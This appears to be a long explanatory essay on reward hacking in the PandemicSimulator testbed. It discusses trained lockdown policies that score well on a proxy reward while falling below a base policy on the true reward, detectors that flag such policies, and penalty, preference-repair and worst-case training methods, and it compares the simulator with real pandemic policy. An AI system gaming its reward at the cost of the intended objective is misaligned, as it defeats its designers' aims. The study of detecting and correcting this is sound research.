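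In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the inquiry's secretary, Connah (2026), accepted that "established" was too definitive. Connah replied that the academic paper behind the figure had not made the scenario clear, and that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model. The regulator had not questioned that finding.

UnHerd (2025) called it "simply not credible" that locking down a week earlier could have almost halved the deaths, and cited a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID deaths by just over 3 percent on average. But the average effect of a lockdown is different from the effect of starting it earlier. If infections double every week and a set of measures stops the growth, starting those measures a week earlier roughly halves the wave that follows. The objection is stronger when applied only to the legal order. If people were already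 avoiding one another voluntarily, the order added less, and issuing only the order earlier would have saved fewer lives.

The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse, who gave evidence to the inquiry, objects to lockdowns themselves. In allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided*, he recalls that many witnesses thought the March lockdown came too late. Most said it should have come one week earlier, while Matt Hancock, then the health minister, said three. Woolhouse agrees that the inquiry was justified in reporting this, but he heard surprisingly little about how the country could have managed without lockdowns, which he says did vast damage. The simulated government has few alternatives to them because it can't control testing or contact tracing, so its main way to avoid a strict lockdown is to impose a milder one sooner.

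The simulator also makes early action look better than it would in practice. Every run contains an epidemic that will spread through the town unless the government acts, so locking down at the first few cases is rarely a false alarm. Real governments see many worrying signals that no epidemic follows, whereas the members of an inquiry held after a pandemic already know which signal was real. A penalty for restrictions imposed without visible danger could crudely represent the harm from false alarms, although Pan and colleagues don't defend it that way.

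### Whether early restrictions lose public support

In Britain, the argument about public consent centered on "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people will put up with strict rules for only so long, so a government should save them for when they are most useful. Boris Johnson, who was prime minister in 2020, raised it again in evidence to the inquiry. The Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioral research to public policy, describes this as decision-making "at odds with behavioural science". (The team worked for the British government in 2020, so it isn't a disinterested witness.)

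However, an international study summarized in The Living Library's *A worldwide assessment of COVID-19 pandemic policy fatigue* found that fatigue was widespread from March to December 2020. People tired of physical distancing, which is hard to keep up, but not of wearing masks, which can become a habit. Fatigue was weaker among retired people and people with chronic illnesses, and in countries where people tend to trust one another. In many richer countries, it later declined.

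These results are about how people cope with restrictions over time, and they don't show that people resent restrictions more when hospitals are empty. In the simulated town, a fatigue penalty would depend on how long the strict rules lasted, whereas the political term, as Pan and colleagues describe it, depends on how visible the epidemic is. The larger policy kept the average stage low, so with a fatigue penalty in place of the political term, it might well have beaten the smaller policy on the true reward too.

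The UK Covid-19 Inquiry lists several things that damaged trust and compliance: complicated rules that differed between the four nations, confusion between advice and law, and reports that ministers and advisers had broken the rules. It does not list locking down early. It found that the "Stay At Home" campaign was effective in getting people to comply with the first lockdown. But that lockdown came late, when the danger was obvious, so it can't show how people would have responded two weeks earlier. Scotland's measures in the autumn of 2020 are a closer example of early action, but the inquiry's finding about them concerns case numbers rather than whether people accepted the restrictions.

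There is decent evidence that long restrictions wear people out and that governments lose trust when they are confusing or hypocritical. The evidence for the specific assumption in the political term is much weaker. That assumption could still be true, particularly in countries with little trust in government. It would also depend on how well the government explained itself, but the simulated government can't explain anything to its residents, who see only whether the hospital is full or empty.

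### What the base-policy test settles

The formal test can be applied without resolving this dispute. Laidlaw and colleagues set the threshold for reward hacking at the base policy's true reward, because a designer whose trained policy scores lower might as well have used the base policy. The proxy-trained policy had a median true reward of −29.57, compared with −12.26 for the base policy, so it falls 17.31 below the threshold and meets the definition.

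The experiment shows that a trained policy hacked the reward. Whether the proxy itself is "hackable" depends on whether the *optimal* policy for it would do the same, and nobody has computed that policy for the town.

A threshold also gives a yes or no when the difference is tiny. One group of policies that Laidlaw and colleagues kept close to the base policy during training had a median of −12.29, which is 0.03 below the threshold. That shortfall is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which is 0.05. Taken literally, the definition makes this reward hacking, but it is more sensible to call it a tie. Reports should therefore always give the size of the shortfall along with the verdict.

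The test also can't be applied to the 2022 policies from the published results, because Pan and colleagues compared larger networks with smaller ones and did not score a base policy. Their paper has the clearest description of a policy that improves both health and restrictions, but the clearest proof of a shortfall comes from Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, whose policy may have behaved differently. Together, the two papers don't show that a single policy locks down early, improves both health and restrictions, and still scores −29.57.

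The test also cannot show whether the true reward is the right one, because it scores both policies with that reward. The inquiry's figure of 23,000 deaths comes from the same kind of comparison. The base policy is what the government actually did, the score is the number of deaths, and acting earlier scores better.

It is possible to work out how much of the political term someone has to accept before the verdict follows. Let P be a policy's total proxy reward and C its political cost at the published weight. A reader who gives political cost only a fraction w of that weight would score the policy as P − wC. The trained policy then falls below the base policy if

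w × (extra political cost) > gain in proxy reward

At full weight the shortfall is 17.31, so the extra political cost must equal the gain plus 17.31. The verdict therefore changes at

w = gain / (gain + 17.31)

The published scores set an upper limit on the gain, though they don't include the gain itself. Every term in Liu and colleagues' formulas is a penalty, and the proxy lacks only the political one, so the base policy's proxy score is between −12.26 and 0. No policy can score above 0, so the gain is at most 12.26, and w is at most 12.26 ÷ 29.57, or about 0.41.

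Anyone who gives political cost at least 42 percent of its published weight must therefore agree that the median policy did worse than the base policy. The real threshold is probably much lower, because a gain of 12.26 would require a trained policy with no illness and no restrictions. The result is therefore fairly robust to disagreement about the weight, but not to disagreement about the form of the term. Someone who thinks the public objects to long lockdowns, not early ones, would need to rescore the policies with a different formula.

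### Three diagnoses

A fall in the true reward can have at least three explanations, and they call for different responses.

The program may have exploited a gap in the proxy. Pan and colleagues found a clear case in the Atari game Riverraid, where they rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some policies used a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running. The plane survived without shooting, but this was clearly not a good way to play. If the lockdown program did something similar, the remedy is to fix the proxy or the simulator.

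A lower true reward can also reflect a disagreement about values, which debugging can't settle because people agree about what the policy did but not about whether it was good. In the insulin experiments, for example, Pan and colleagues trained policies to reduce a patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. The researchers calculated that, at $0.32 a unit of insulin and $1,350 an emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than it saved. They counted this as misalignment from the perspective of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, but a patient who can afford the insulin would presumably prefer the larger network. Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the two rewards, so in their version the same preference for safety over savings would count in a policy's favor.

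The third possibility is that the designers chose the true reward badly and would reject its ranking if they saw the consequences. Suppose they included political cost because they feared that people would stop complying, but people turned out to comply with early lockdowns. The designers' values wouldn't have changed, but the political cost term would be penalizing a harm that doesn't happen. In that case the "true" reward is itself a proxy, and a faulty standard for judging the policy.

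An exploited gap is the least convincing explanation for the larger policy from 2022. Its restrictions kept people out of hospital, which is what the health term is for, so they weren't a trick like the stalled plane. The policy also needed fewer restrictions. The remaining disagreement could be a dispute about values or a mistake in the true reward, depending on how a real public would react, and there is too little evidence to tell. Laidlaw and colleagues' policy could be a more ordinary case of exploitation, especially if it kept strict rules in place long after they were useful.

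### What to inspect

A single total can't separate these explanations. Here are made-up scores for the base policy and two trained policies, using the testbed's four terms and the published totals:

| Term | Base policy | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | −6.00 | −1.50 | −0.50 |
| Restrictions | −4.50 | −3.00 | −9.60 |
| Changes of stage | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Proxy total | −10.70 | −4.70 | −10.40 |
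| Political cost | −1.56 | −24.87 | −19.17 |
| True total | −12.26 | −29.57 | −29.57 |

Policies X and Y have the same true reward, and both would count as reward hacking. Policy X beats the base policy on illness and restrictions, so it counts as reward hacking only because of the political term. It would stop counting if the weight on that term fell below about 26 percent of its published value. Policy Y reduces illness but more than doubles the burden of restrictions, and it barely improves the proxy. It would stop counting only if the political weight fell below about 2 percent of its published value. Experimenters already compute the four numbers that add up to the true reward, so publishing them would require no extra computation.

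The next step is to plot the daily political penalty beside the stage, known infections and hospital numbers, to see whether the penalties come in the first two weeks, as early lockdown implies, or throughout the run. If most come after the outbreak has ended, few supporters of early action would defend the policy.

Experimenters can also score the same runs with other plausible political terms, without any new training. One version could penalize the number of days spent at strict stages, and another could stop the penalty as soon as known cases start to rise. If the proxy-trained policy scores below the base policy under all of them, the choice of formula matters little. If the ranking flips, the result depends mostly on the formula, and the experimenters should explain why they chose it.

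The designers could check whether the true reward matches what they want by judging which run in a pair is better before seeing any scores. This works better before training, because people easily explain away a result they already know. If the designers agree with one another but the true reward ranks the runs differently, the reward needs correcting. Disagreement among the designers reflects a difference in values.

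A modeler could also build the claim about consent into the simulator instead of the reward. Compliance is currently fixed, but it could be made to fall when residents face strict rules without seeing any illness, or when strict rules go on for too long. Lost consent would then cause infections, and even the proxy would reflect some of the damage. If a policy still locked down early and kept the hospital empty under those conditions, it would be hard to call it misaligned for losing the public's cooperation. People might still object to early restrictions as an imposition in themselves, but no simulation could settle that disagreement about values.

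## Detecting and correcting the misaligned policies

The checks in the last section need the true reward, which a real government wouldn't have. Researchers have used the simulated town to test several ways of doing without the true reward. Pan and colleagues tried to pick out bad policies after training. Later groups changed the training by keeping the policy close to a base policy, correcting the proxy with judgments about which epidemics went better, or assuming the worst about what the proxy leaves out.

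### Comparing an unknown policy with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues started from one trusted policy that people had checked and found acceptable, a small network with two layers of 16 units. A detector then had to sort 13 policies, six problematic and seven acceptable, without access to the true reward.

Their detectors run the unknown policy through 32 simulated epidemics of 200 days. On each day, they take the situation the unknown policy has reached and compute what both policies would do there. They then measure how far apart the two sets of action probabilities are. One measure is the Hellinger distance, which they define as

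H(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√p − √q)²

where p and q are the two policies' probabilities for the same action. It is 0 if the policies agree exactly and 1 if they never choose the same action. Suppose a few tests have come back positive. The trusted policy keeps the stage with probability 0.90 and raises it with probability 0.05, while the unknown policy does the reverse. The distance is then 0.53. The other measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two, using logarithms instead of square roots.

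Finally, the detector scores the policy by either the mean or the range (largest minus smallest) of the daily distances. A higher score means a more suspicious policy.

| Detector | AUROC | Pairs ranked correctly | False alarms when it catches all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Jensen-Shannon | 45.2% | 19 of 42 | 5 of 7 |
| Mean Hellinger | 59.5% | 25 of 42 | 4 of 7 |
| Range of Hellinger | 88.1% | 37 of 42 | 1 of 7 |

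AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing gives 50 percent. Six problematic and seven acceptable policies make 42 pairs, and ranking 37 of them correctly gives 88.1 percent. The last column follows from the same paper's F-1 scores, which combine missed policies and false alarms at the best possible threshold.

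Together, the two scores show that all five of the range detector's mistakes involve the same acceptable policy, which it ranked above five of the six problematic ones. If the researcher who labeled the policies had called that one ambiguous and left it out, the detector would have scored 100 percent.

A detector that assigned scores at random would get at least 37 pairs right only about 1 percent of the time, so the result is probably not luck, even allowing for the two detectors that failed. But with 13 policies the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so on a larger set of similar policies the detector might score below 70 percent or close to 100. The false-alarm figures are also optimistic, because choosing the best threshold requires the labels.

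The range may work better than the mean because a policy that locks down early differs greatly from the trusted one on only a few days. For example, it might differ by 0.53 on ten days out of 200 and by 0.02 on the rest, for a mean distance of about 0.05. A harmless policy that differs by 0.06 every day has a higher mean but a range of zero, while the policy that locks down early has a range of 0.51. Pan and colleagues don't test this explanation.

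The detector could also be responding to network size. The 13 policies vary in network size, and the trusted policy is small while the problematic ones tend to be large. If large networks give more extreme probabilities, they will look unusual whether or not they behave badly. Adding some large policies trained on the true reward would test this, since a good detector should not flag them. They would be a hard test even if size had no effect, because a policy that performs much better than the trusted one also differs from it.

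### Penalties on actions

Pan and colleagues suggest using a detector during training to steer the policy away from suspicious behavior. They warn that training would then also reward any policy that fools the detector.

Laidlaw and colleagues use a related approach, with their base policy in place of the trusted one. They train the policy to maximize

J(π, R̃) − λ · D

where J(π, R̃) is the proxy return, D measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

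The simplest choice for D is the average daily difference between the two policies' action probabilities. Developers who train chatbots on human ratings commonly use a penalty of this kind. This average is close to the mean detectors above and has a similar weakness.

Small differences in action add up over an epidemic. Suppose that on a quiet day the base policy has a 5 percent chance of raising the stage and a 5 percent chance of lowering it, while the trained policy has a 15 percent chance of raising it and the same chance of lowering it as the base policy. The two could choose the same action on nine days out of ten. Ignoring the limits at stages 0 and 4, the trained policy will still be three stages higher on average after 30 days. The penalty measures the small difference on each of those days but not the resulting strict lockdown.

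Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in every environment. In their counterexample, the trained policy doubles a small chance of entering a bad situation that it can never leave and that the proxy scores as good. If the daily chance rises from 1 to 2 percent, the chance of being stuck there after 100 days rises from 63 to 87 percent.

### Penalties on occupancy measures

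The alternative is to compare where the policies end up. An occupancy penalty measures the difference between their occupancy measures, μ_π and μ_base. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the square root of the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ² = E_π[ μ_π / μ_base − 1 ]

The average is over the situations the trained policy visits and the actions it takes there. If the trained policy visits a situation 45 times as often as the base policy does, that situation contributes a ratio of 45 to the average. The more common KL divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio, about 3.8, so it penalizes visits to situations that are rare under the base policy much less.

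They also prove a guarantee. If the proxy's correlation with the true reward under the base policy is r, then

(true gain) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [ (proxy gain) / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, and σ_R and σ_R̃ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under it. The guarantee covers only policies that do only things the base policy sometimes does.

The made-up town with three kinds of day shows how this works. There, the base policy spent 2 days in 100 on early restrictions and the proxy-trained policy spent 90, which gives a χ² of 39.5. The proxy gain is 0.76 standard deviations, but the penalty is 1.18, so the theorem allows the true reward to fall by up to 0.063 a day. It does fall by 0.063. Now take a more cautious policy with 6 days of early restrictions, 38 days of hospital overflow instead of 48, and 56 open days. Its χ² is only 0.11, and the theorem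 guarantees a gain of at least 0.020 a day. The actual gain is 0.021. (The bound is this tight because the example is so simple.)

Nobody can count visits to every possible situation in the real simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a discriminator, to estimate the odds that a given situation came from the trained policy rather than the base policy. These odds give the ratio in the formula. Each training round runs both policies, updates the discriminator, subtracts the penalty from each day's reward, and updates the trained policy.

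These are the median true rewards at the best strength for each penalty:

| What the penalty compares | χ² | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | −12.29 | −12.20 |
| Situations and actions | −11.17 | −11.73 |
| Situations only | −10.68 | −10.24 |

The base policy scored −12.26, so the action penalties prevented reward hacking only by producing policies no better than the base policy. The occupancy penalties did improve on it, with a best score of −10.24. That is about a fifth of the way to the −2.65 scored by the policy trained on the true reward. Some of the remaining gap may be impossible for any method of this kind to close, since much better policies may lead to situations that the base policy hardly ever visits.

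KL achieved the best score, although the theory favors χ². But the KL runs varied more, and the experiments covered 14 strengths for KL and only seven for χ².

### How strong the penalty has to be

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength by looking at the true reward, which a real designer couldn't do. The full χ² results show how much depends on that choice. Each entry is the median of five training runs, with the standard deviation:

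| Strength λ | Actions | Situations only | Situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | −17.60 ± 1.78 | −12.59 ± 1.63 | −27.16 ± 12.83 |
| 0.0016 | −36.16 ± 3.25 | −11.25 ± 10.08 | −11.17 ± 0.19 |
| 0.004 | −34.16 ± 12.90 | −10.88 ± 0.91 | −11.65 ± 2.12 |
| 0.008 | −12.45 ± 0.25 | −10.99 ± 3.13 | −12.02 ± 0.18 |
| 0.016 | −12.31 ± 0.08 | −10.68 ± 0.17 | −12.18 ± 0.46 |
| 0.04 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −10.78 ± 0.12 | −12.34 ± 0.10 |
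| 0.08 | −12.39 ± 0.04 | −10.73 ± 0.84 | −12.20 ± 0.11 |

At every setting, the action penalty either fails to prevent reward hacking or keeps the policy at the base policy's level of performance. The χ² penalty on situations avoids both problems at almost every strength tested.

With KL, the median score rises sharply as the penalty on situations gets stronger, from −58.08 at a strength of 0.006, which is worse than with no penalty, to −10.60 at 0.012. A designer without the true reward couldn't tell whether the penalty was strong enough to avoid the low scores. Setting it too strong is usually safer than setting it too weak, because most strong settings score close to the base policy or somewhat above it.

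Some failures also don't show in the medians. At 0.0016, the χ² penalty on situations has a respectable median of −11.25, but a standard deviation of 10 means that at least one of the five runs performed very badly. Anyone who trained only one policy at that setting could have gotten a bad one.

### Repairing the reward with preferences

Penalties leave the proxy as it is. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to fix it, by adding a learned correction g to the proxy reward for each step. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, repeats four steps:

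1. Train a policy on the current reward, which at first is just the proxy.
2. Run this policy and a reference policy, which in the pandemic town imitates earlier mitigation strategies.
3. Have a judge compare pairs of runs, one from each policy, and pick the better one.
4. Adjust g so that the corrected reward agrees with the judge, then start again.

Comparing the trained policy with the reference policy focuses the judge on the behavior that needs correcting. If the trained policy locks down early and the judge keeps preferring the reference runs, the proxy must be giving too much reward to something about early lockdown.

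The standard way to fit such a correction assumes that the judge prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the runs' total rewards. The fitting procedure then looks for the g that makes the observed choices most likely. But many corrections would do. Suppose the proxy gives −5 to an early-lockdown run and −12 to a reference run, and the judge prefers the reference run. The correction could lower the first score or raise the second. Raising the second would teach the next policy to copy the reference policy's mediocre decisions.

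Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore add two terms to the fitting procedure. The first keeps the correction g near zero for pairs of runs that the proxy already ranked correctly. The second applies to pairs it ranked wrongly and keeps g near zero on the preferred run, so most of the correction applies to the rejected run. This suits proxies that assign too much reward, such as one that omits political cost. Both terms weaken over the rounds, so the method can still correct a proxy that assigns too little.

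In PandemicSimulator, the repaired reward produced policies that outperformed the reference policy. After two rounds of correction, they scored substantially higher than those from every competing method, including Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties and learning a reward from preferences alone, and were more stable from one round to the next. When the researchers trained policies on the repaired reward for longer, the true reward stayed the same or improved, so the correction hadn't just replaced one loophole with another. Without the two extra fitting terms, the results were worse and less stable. The averages come from only three training runs per method.

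Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated all the preferences from the true reward, using the formula above, rather than having people judge the epidemics, because collecting so many preferences from experts would have been too expensive. Generating preferences this way is standard practice, but it makes the repair easier in two ways.

The simulated judge errs mostly when two runs are nearly equal. If the formula uses totals on the scale of the published scores, the judge picks the wrong run 27 percent of the time when they differ by 1 point and practically never when they differ by 17, the gap between the base policy and the proxy-trained policy. Real people might misjudge even large differences, particularly when each run covers 192 days of stages, tests and hospital numbers. The method was also tested with noisier preferences.

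The simulated judge also penalizes early lockdown exactly as much as the true reward does. People who think governments should lock down early would prefer the runs that do so, and the method would leave that part of the proxy unchanged. That might be the right outcome, but the experiment can't show how the method handles judges who disagree with one another.

The researchers also prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that judges never make mistakes and compare the quality of the decisions rather than how the epidemic happened to turn out, but the simulated judge meets neither condition.

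### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues keep the proxy but stop treating it as the only candidate. They consider every reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This looks like a search within a search, but the inner one has an exact solution. If G is the policy's proxy gain over the reference policy, in standard deviations, training maximizes

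r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

This formula resembles Laidlaw and colleagues' occupancy penalty, except that it subtracts G² from χ². The policy has to change its behavior somewhat to gain any proxy reward, and the formula doesn't penalize that part of the change.

Considering every possible reward can make a policy too cautious, so a second version, Linear Max-Min, considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. For the pandemic town, these features are the proxy's three terms, for infection, lower stages and smooth changes, and do not include political cost.

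| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward | Difference (political cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −12.01 | −12.01 | 0.00 |
| Occupancy penalty, rerun | −12.84 | −10.61 | 2.23 |
| Same, with a better-trained discriminator | −11.06 | −11.06 | 0.00 |
| Max-Min | −11.01 | −11.01 | 0.00 |
| Linear Max-Min | −9.90 | −5.93 | 3.97 |

Max-Min beat the reference policy by 1 point and incurred no political cost. But almost all of its advantage over the rerun penalty seems to come from training the discriminator more thoroughly. That change alone raised the score from −12.84 to −11.06, and the new objective added only another 0.05. The extra discriminator training increased the total training time from about 14 hours to 19.

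Linear Max-Min earned the most true reward, even though it incurred the most political cost. It couldn't guard against political cost because that term was missing from its list, but its improvements in illness and restrictions more than made up for this. (Its true reward may be even higher. Its score on the normalized scale that Liu and colleagues also report corresponds to −9.09, so one of the two figures probably contains an error.) When the researchers added political cost to the list for evaluation, the worst-case reward for this policy put most of its weight on that term. The method can therefore show that omitting a term is dangerous, but only after someone has thought of that term.

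The reference policy's political cost of zero is surprising, because some of the strategies it imitates lock down early. Either the political term is narrower than Pan and colleagues' description of it, or the reference policy rarely triggers it. If the political cost is zero on every day the reference policy produces, the proxy and the true reward are identical there and their correlation, r, is 1. Laidlaw and colleagues' theory sets the penalty strength in proportion to √(1 − r²), so the penalty would be zero. All the harm would then come from situations that the reference policy never visits, which the theory's guarantee doesn't cover.

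Liu and colleagues tried values of r from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept 0.7, which had the best worst-case score, rather than using a measured correlation. This doesn't require the true reward, an advantage over how Laidlaw and colleagues chose their penalty strengths. In the pandemic town, 0.7 also gave the highest true reward. Max-Min scored between −11.01 and −11.20 for r of 0.7 or more, but between −13 and −19 for every lower value.

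A low r should make training more cautious, and the most cautious policy would copy the reference policy and score −12.01. Scores of −19 therefore suggest that training went wrong, perhaps because the discriminator misidentified which situations were rare.

### Comparing the methods

The papers report their results on different scales. Laidlaw and colleagues give raw true rewards. Liu and colleagues give both raw and normalized rewards, with normalized scores of 1.25 for Max-Min and 3.65 for Linear Max-Min. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set the reference policy to 0 and a policy trained on the true reward to 1, and cut off anything below −1. A score of 1.25 on Liu and colleagues' normalized scale is therefore not comparable to a score near 1 on Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' scale.

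The raw scores from the first two papers can be put on the 0-to-1 scale, using each paper's own reference score as 0 and −2.65 as 1:

| Method | Paper | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Best action penalty | Laidlaw and colleagues | 0.01 |
| Best occupancy penalty | Laidlaw and colleagues | 0.21 |
| Occupancy penalty, rerun | Liu and colleagues | −0.09 |
| Max-Min | Liu and colleagues | 0.11 |
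| Linear Max-Min | Liu and colleagues | 0.23 |

The results for Linear Max-Min and the best occupancy penalty are too close to show which is better. The rerun probably did worse than the original in part because Liu and colleagues used a χ² penalty instead of the penalty that had scored best, the KL penalty on situations.

The preference results don't belong in this table, even though they already use a 0-to-1 scale. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set 1 to the score from their own training runs on the true reward, which may differ from −2.65. Their method also gets information about the true reward from the simulated judge, while the penalties and worst-case training get none once their strength is set.

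## Checking the trade-offs against real pandemic policy

Researchers graded every correction method by the testbed's true reward, so a good grade means little for a real government unless that reward resembles what governments weigh in an epidemic. The hospital term has a close counterpart in Austin, Texas, but the other terms are harder to match. Spencer Fox and Lauren Meyers worked on both the simulator and Austin's alert system.

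### Hospital capacity as a limit

In May 2020, Austin introduced a staged alert system for its metropolitan area of about 2.2 million people. Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) describe its design in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity with minimal closures*. The four stages run from blue (masks and distancing recommended) through yellow and orange to red (stay at home). The stage depends only on the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions. In the plan they calculated for the year from October 2020, the city moves to yellow when the average passes 10 a day, to orange at 20 and to red at 120. It relaxes restrictions when the average falls below the same thresholds, but every stage lasts at least 14 days.

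They found these thresholds by simulation. Among all the plans that kept COVID-19 patients within the area's 331 intensive care beds in at least 95 percent of simulated epidemics, they looked for the one with the lightest restrictions:

minimize E[ Σ cost(stageₜ) ] subject to P( ICU patients ≤ 331 on every day ) ≥ 0.95

The 2020 reward for PandemicSimulator covers the same two concerns, but it allows some overflow in exchange for fewer restrictions. Going two patients over capacity lowers the reward less than a day of full lockdown does, but going three over lowers it more. Austin's planners rejected any plan with more than a 5 percent risk of overflow, however many days of restrictions it saved.

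Under a limit, unlike a penalty, an overflow of one patient counts the same as an overflow of a thousand if it falls within the permitted 5 percent, and a plan earns no credit for keeping the hospital emptier than the limit requires.

Yang and colleagues compared their plan with four others, using 300 new simulated epidemics for each:

| Plan | Trigger for the red stage | Median days at red | Risk of exceeding ICU capacity |
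|---|---|---|---|
| Austin's optimized plan | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Optimized, yellow and red only | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Optimized for all hospital beds | 200 admissions a day | 0 | 20% |
| French triggers | 60% of ICU beds in use | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard triggers | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

The plan for all hospital beds usually avoids the red stage altogether. A government that merely penalized overflow might well choose it, but Austin's limit rules it out.

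In the Austin simulations, the French triggers led to more days of lockdown and a much higher risk of overflow than Austin's plan, because they brought in strict rules too late. The testbed's political term encourages the same delay, since it favors waiting until the wards fill up.

In October 2020, Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of ICU capacity from 331 beds to 200 because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The planners lowered the alert triggers, and the city moved to its red alert level on December 23. The number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care peaked on January 12, just under the 200-bed capacity. By late March 2021, the county had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole. Many things besides the alert system could explain that difference, so the January peak is better evidence that the plan worked.

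The simulated town also has far more hospital capacity per resident than Austin had. Its hospital has ten places per 1,000 residents, while Austin had 0.15 ICU beds per 1,000 at the higher estimate, and about 0.7 beds even counting all 1,500 available for COVID-19 patients. Relative to population, filling the simulated hospital would take about 15 times as many patients as filling those 1,500 beds. A policy trained on the 2020 reward can therefore let many more people fall seriously ill before it incurs any health penalty.

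### What a day of lockdown costs

Kompella and colleagues call their economic costs arbitrary, and Austin's planners didn't measure theirs either. Yang and colleagues made each stage ten times as costly per day as the one below, which puts far more weight on avoiding the strictest stage than the simulator's reward does. Two weeks at red cost as much as 140 days at orange, whereas two weeks at the simulator's stage 4 cost as much as 22 days at stage 3. Austin's planners would therefore accept months of moderate rules to avoid a short lockdown, while a policy trained on the simulator's reward would usually choose the short lockdown.

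The penalties in the 2020 reward can be roughly converted into money. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa et al., 2021) models the US economy in the pandemic, with output of about $321 per worker per day and 60 percent of the population of working age. On those figures, a town of 1,000 people would produce at most about $192,000 a day. UK output in April 2020, the first full month of lockdown, was about a quarter lower than in February. If a day of full lockdown (stage 4) also cuts the town's output by a quarter, it costs about $48,000. The reward sets the penalty for one patient over capacity at two-fifths of a day of full lockdown, or about $19,000 a day.

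Suppose a patient goes ten days without a hospital place, at a total cost of $192,000, and that this raises the chance of death by 20 percentage points. (This is the gap between the simulator's death parameters for adults under 50 with and without hospital care, if both are read as probabilities.) Under the reward, preventing one death is then worth about $960,000. US federal agencies usually use around $10 million when they assess regulations. Matching that figure would require an overflow penalty about ten times larger, and preventing one patient-day of overflow would then justify four days of full lockdown.

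The testbed's prices seem to be even lower. If its infection term counts critically ill patients, as its size suggests, each day of one patient's illness costs $4,800, a tenth as much as a day of full lockdown. Patients aged 50 to 64 spend about 11 days in hospital and about 11 percent of them die, which implies a value of roughly $500,000 per death.

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Most people who died of COVID-19 were old, so an analyst who counted years of life lost would use less than $10 million. The drop in UK output also overstates what the lockdown itself cost. Economics Observatory's *How did Treasury policy makers approach the economic response to Covid 19* points out that people also go out and spend less when they are afraid of infection, so some of the output would have disappeared without any restrictions. A smaller cost per day of lockdown would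 make the reward's implied value of a life even smaller.

This fear effect casts doubt on the form of the economic term as well as its size. The simulator's economic penalty is zero at stage 0, even during a severe outbreak, when many customers would stay home anyway. The simulator therefore exaggerates how much the economy gains from staying open.

The simulator's economic cost also stops on the day the restrictions end, while real costs last longer. In Trott and colleagues' model, unemployment rises after a state tightens its rules and then gradually falls. Government debt lasts longer still. At a November hearing, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) heard that tax revenue fell with output while spending rose, and that the resulting borrowing contributed to a near tripling of public debt since 2008.

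### Costs that the rewards leave out

Neither the 2020 reward nor the testbed's true reward has a term for deaths. Trott and colleagues measure health only by deaths, and *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (Chen and Zilka, 2025) counts deaths separately from infections. Such a term would be easy to add, since the simulator already records each death. It would matter most when the hospital has room, because the 2020 reward then has no penalty for a death.

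Schooling is harder to add because the fixed stages don't let the simulated government close offices and keep the school open. England made roughly that choice in November 2020, when it closed pubs and non-essential shops but left schools open. Even if the reward had a term for lost lessons, the program could reduce the loss only by relaxing all the other restrictions to stage 1 as well. *Exploring the Pareto Front of Multi-Objective COVID-19 Mitigation Policies Using Reinforcement Learning* (Reymond, Hayes and colleagues, 2022) lets its program set school, work and leisure contacts separately, but it doesn't measure lost learning either.

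The rewards also treat the town as a single unit. The penalty for a day at stage 4 is the same whether the losses are spread evenly or fall entirely on the shop workers. Trott and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their model, where unemployment and restrictions affect everyone in the same way because they lacked data on different social groups. Chen and Zilka's results suggest the differences between places could be large. When they raised daily contacts per person from 10 to 15, to represent a denser city, the economic cost of controlling the disease more than doubled. At 20 contacts it nearly tripled.

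The simulated hospital has a fixed capacity of ten places and treats only COVID-19 patients, so an overflow can't harm patients with other illnesses, and those illnesses can't take up beds. Yang and colleagues cite disruption to cancer care in the UK and to bowel surgery in Italy during COVID-19 surges, and other illnesses took up hospital beds in Austin in October 2020.

### Changing the rules and keeping people on side

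The 2020 reward includes a small penalty for each change of stage. Researchers who wanted realistic policies mostly limited how often the rules could change instead. Yang and colleagues required at least 14 days at each stage, and Trott and colleagues required 28 days between changes. Neither group derived its number of days from measurements of the harm caused by changing the rules.

Besides preventing confusion, such a limit can determine how long a typical lockdown lasts. In the Austin simulations, the median time at red was exactly 14 days, the minimum allowed, because admissions had often fallen far enough by then for the city to relax restrictions.

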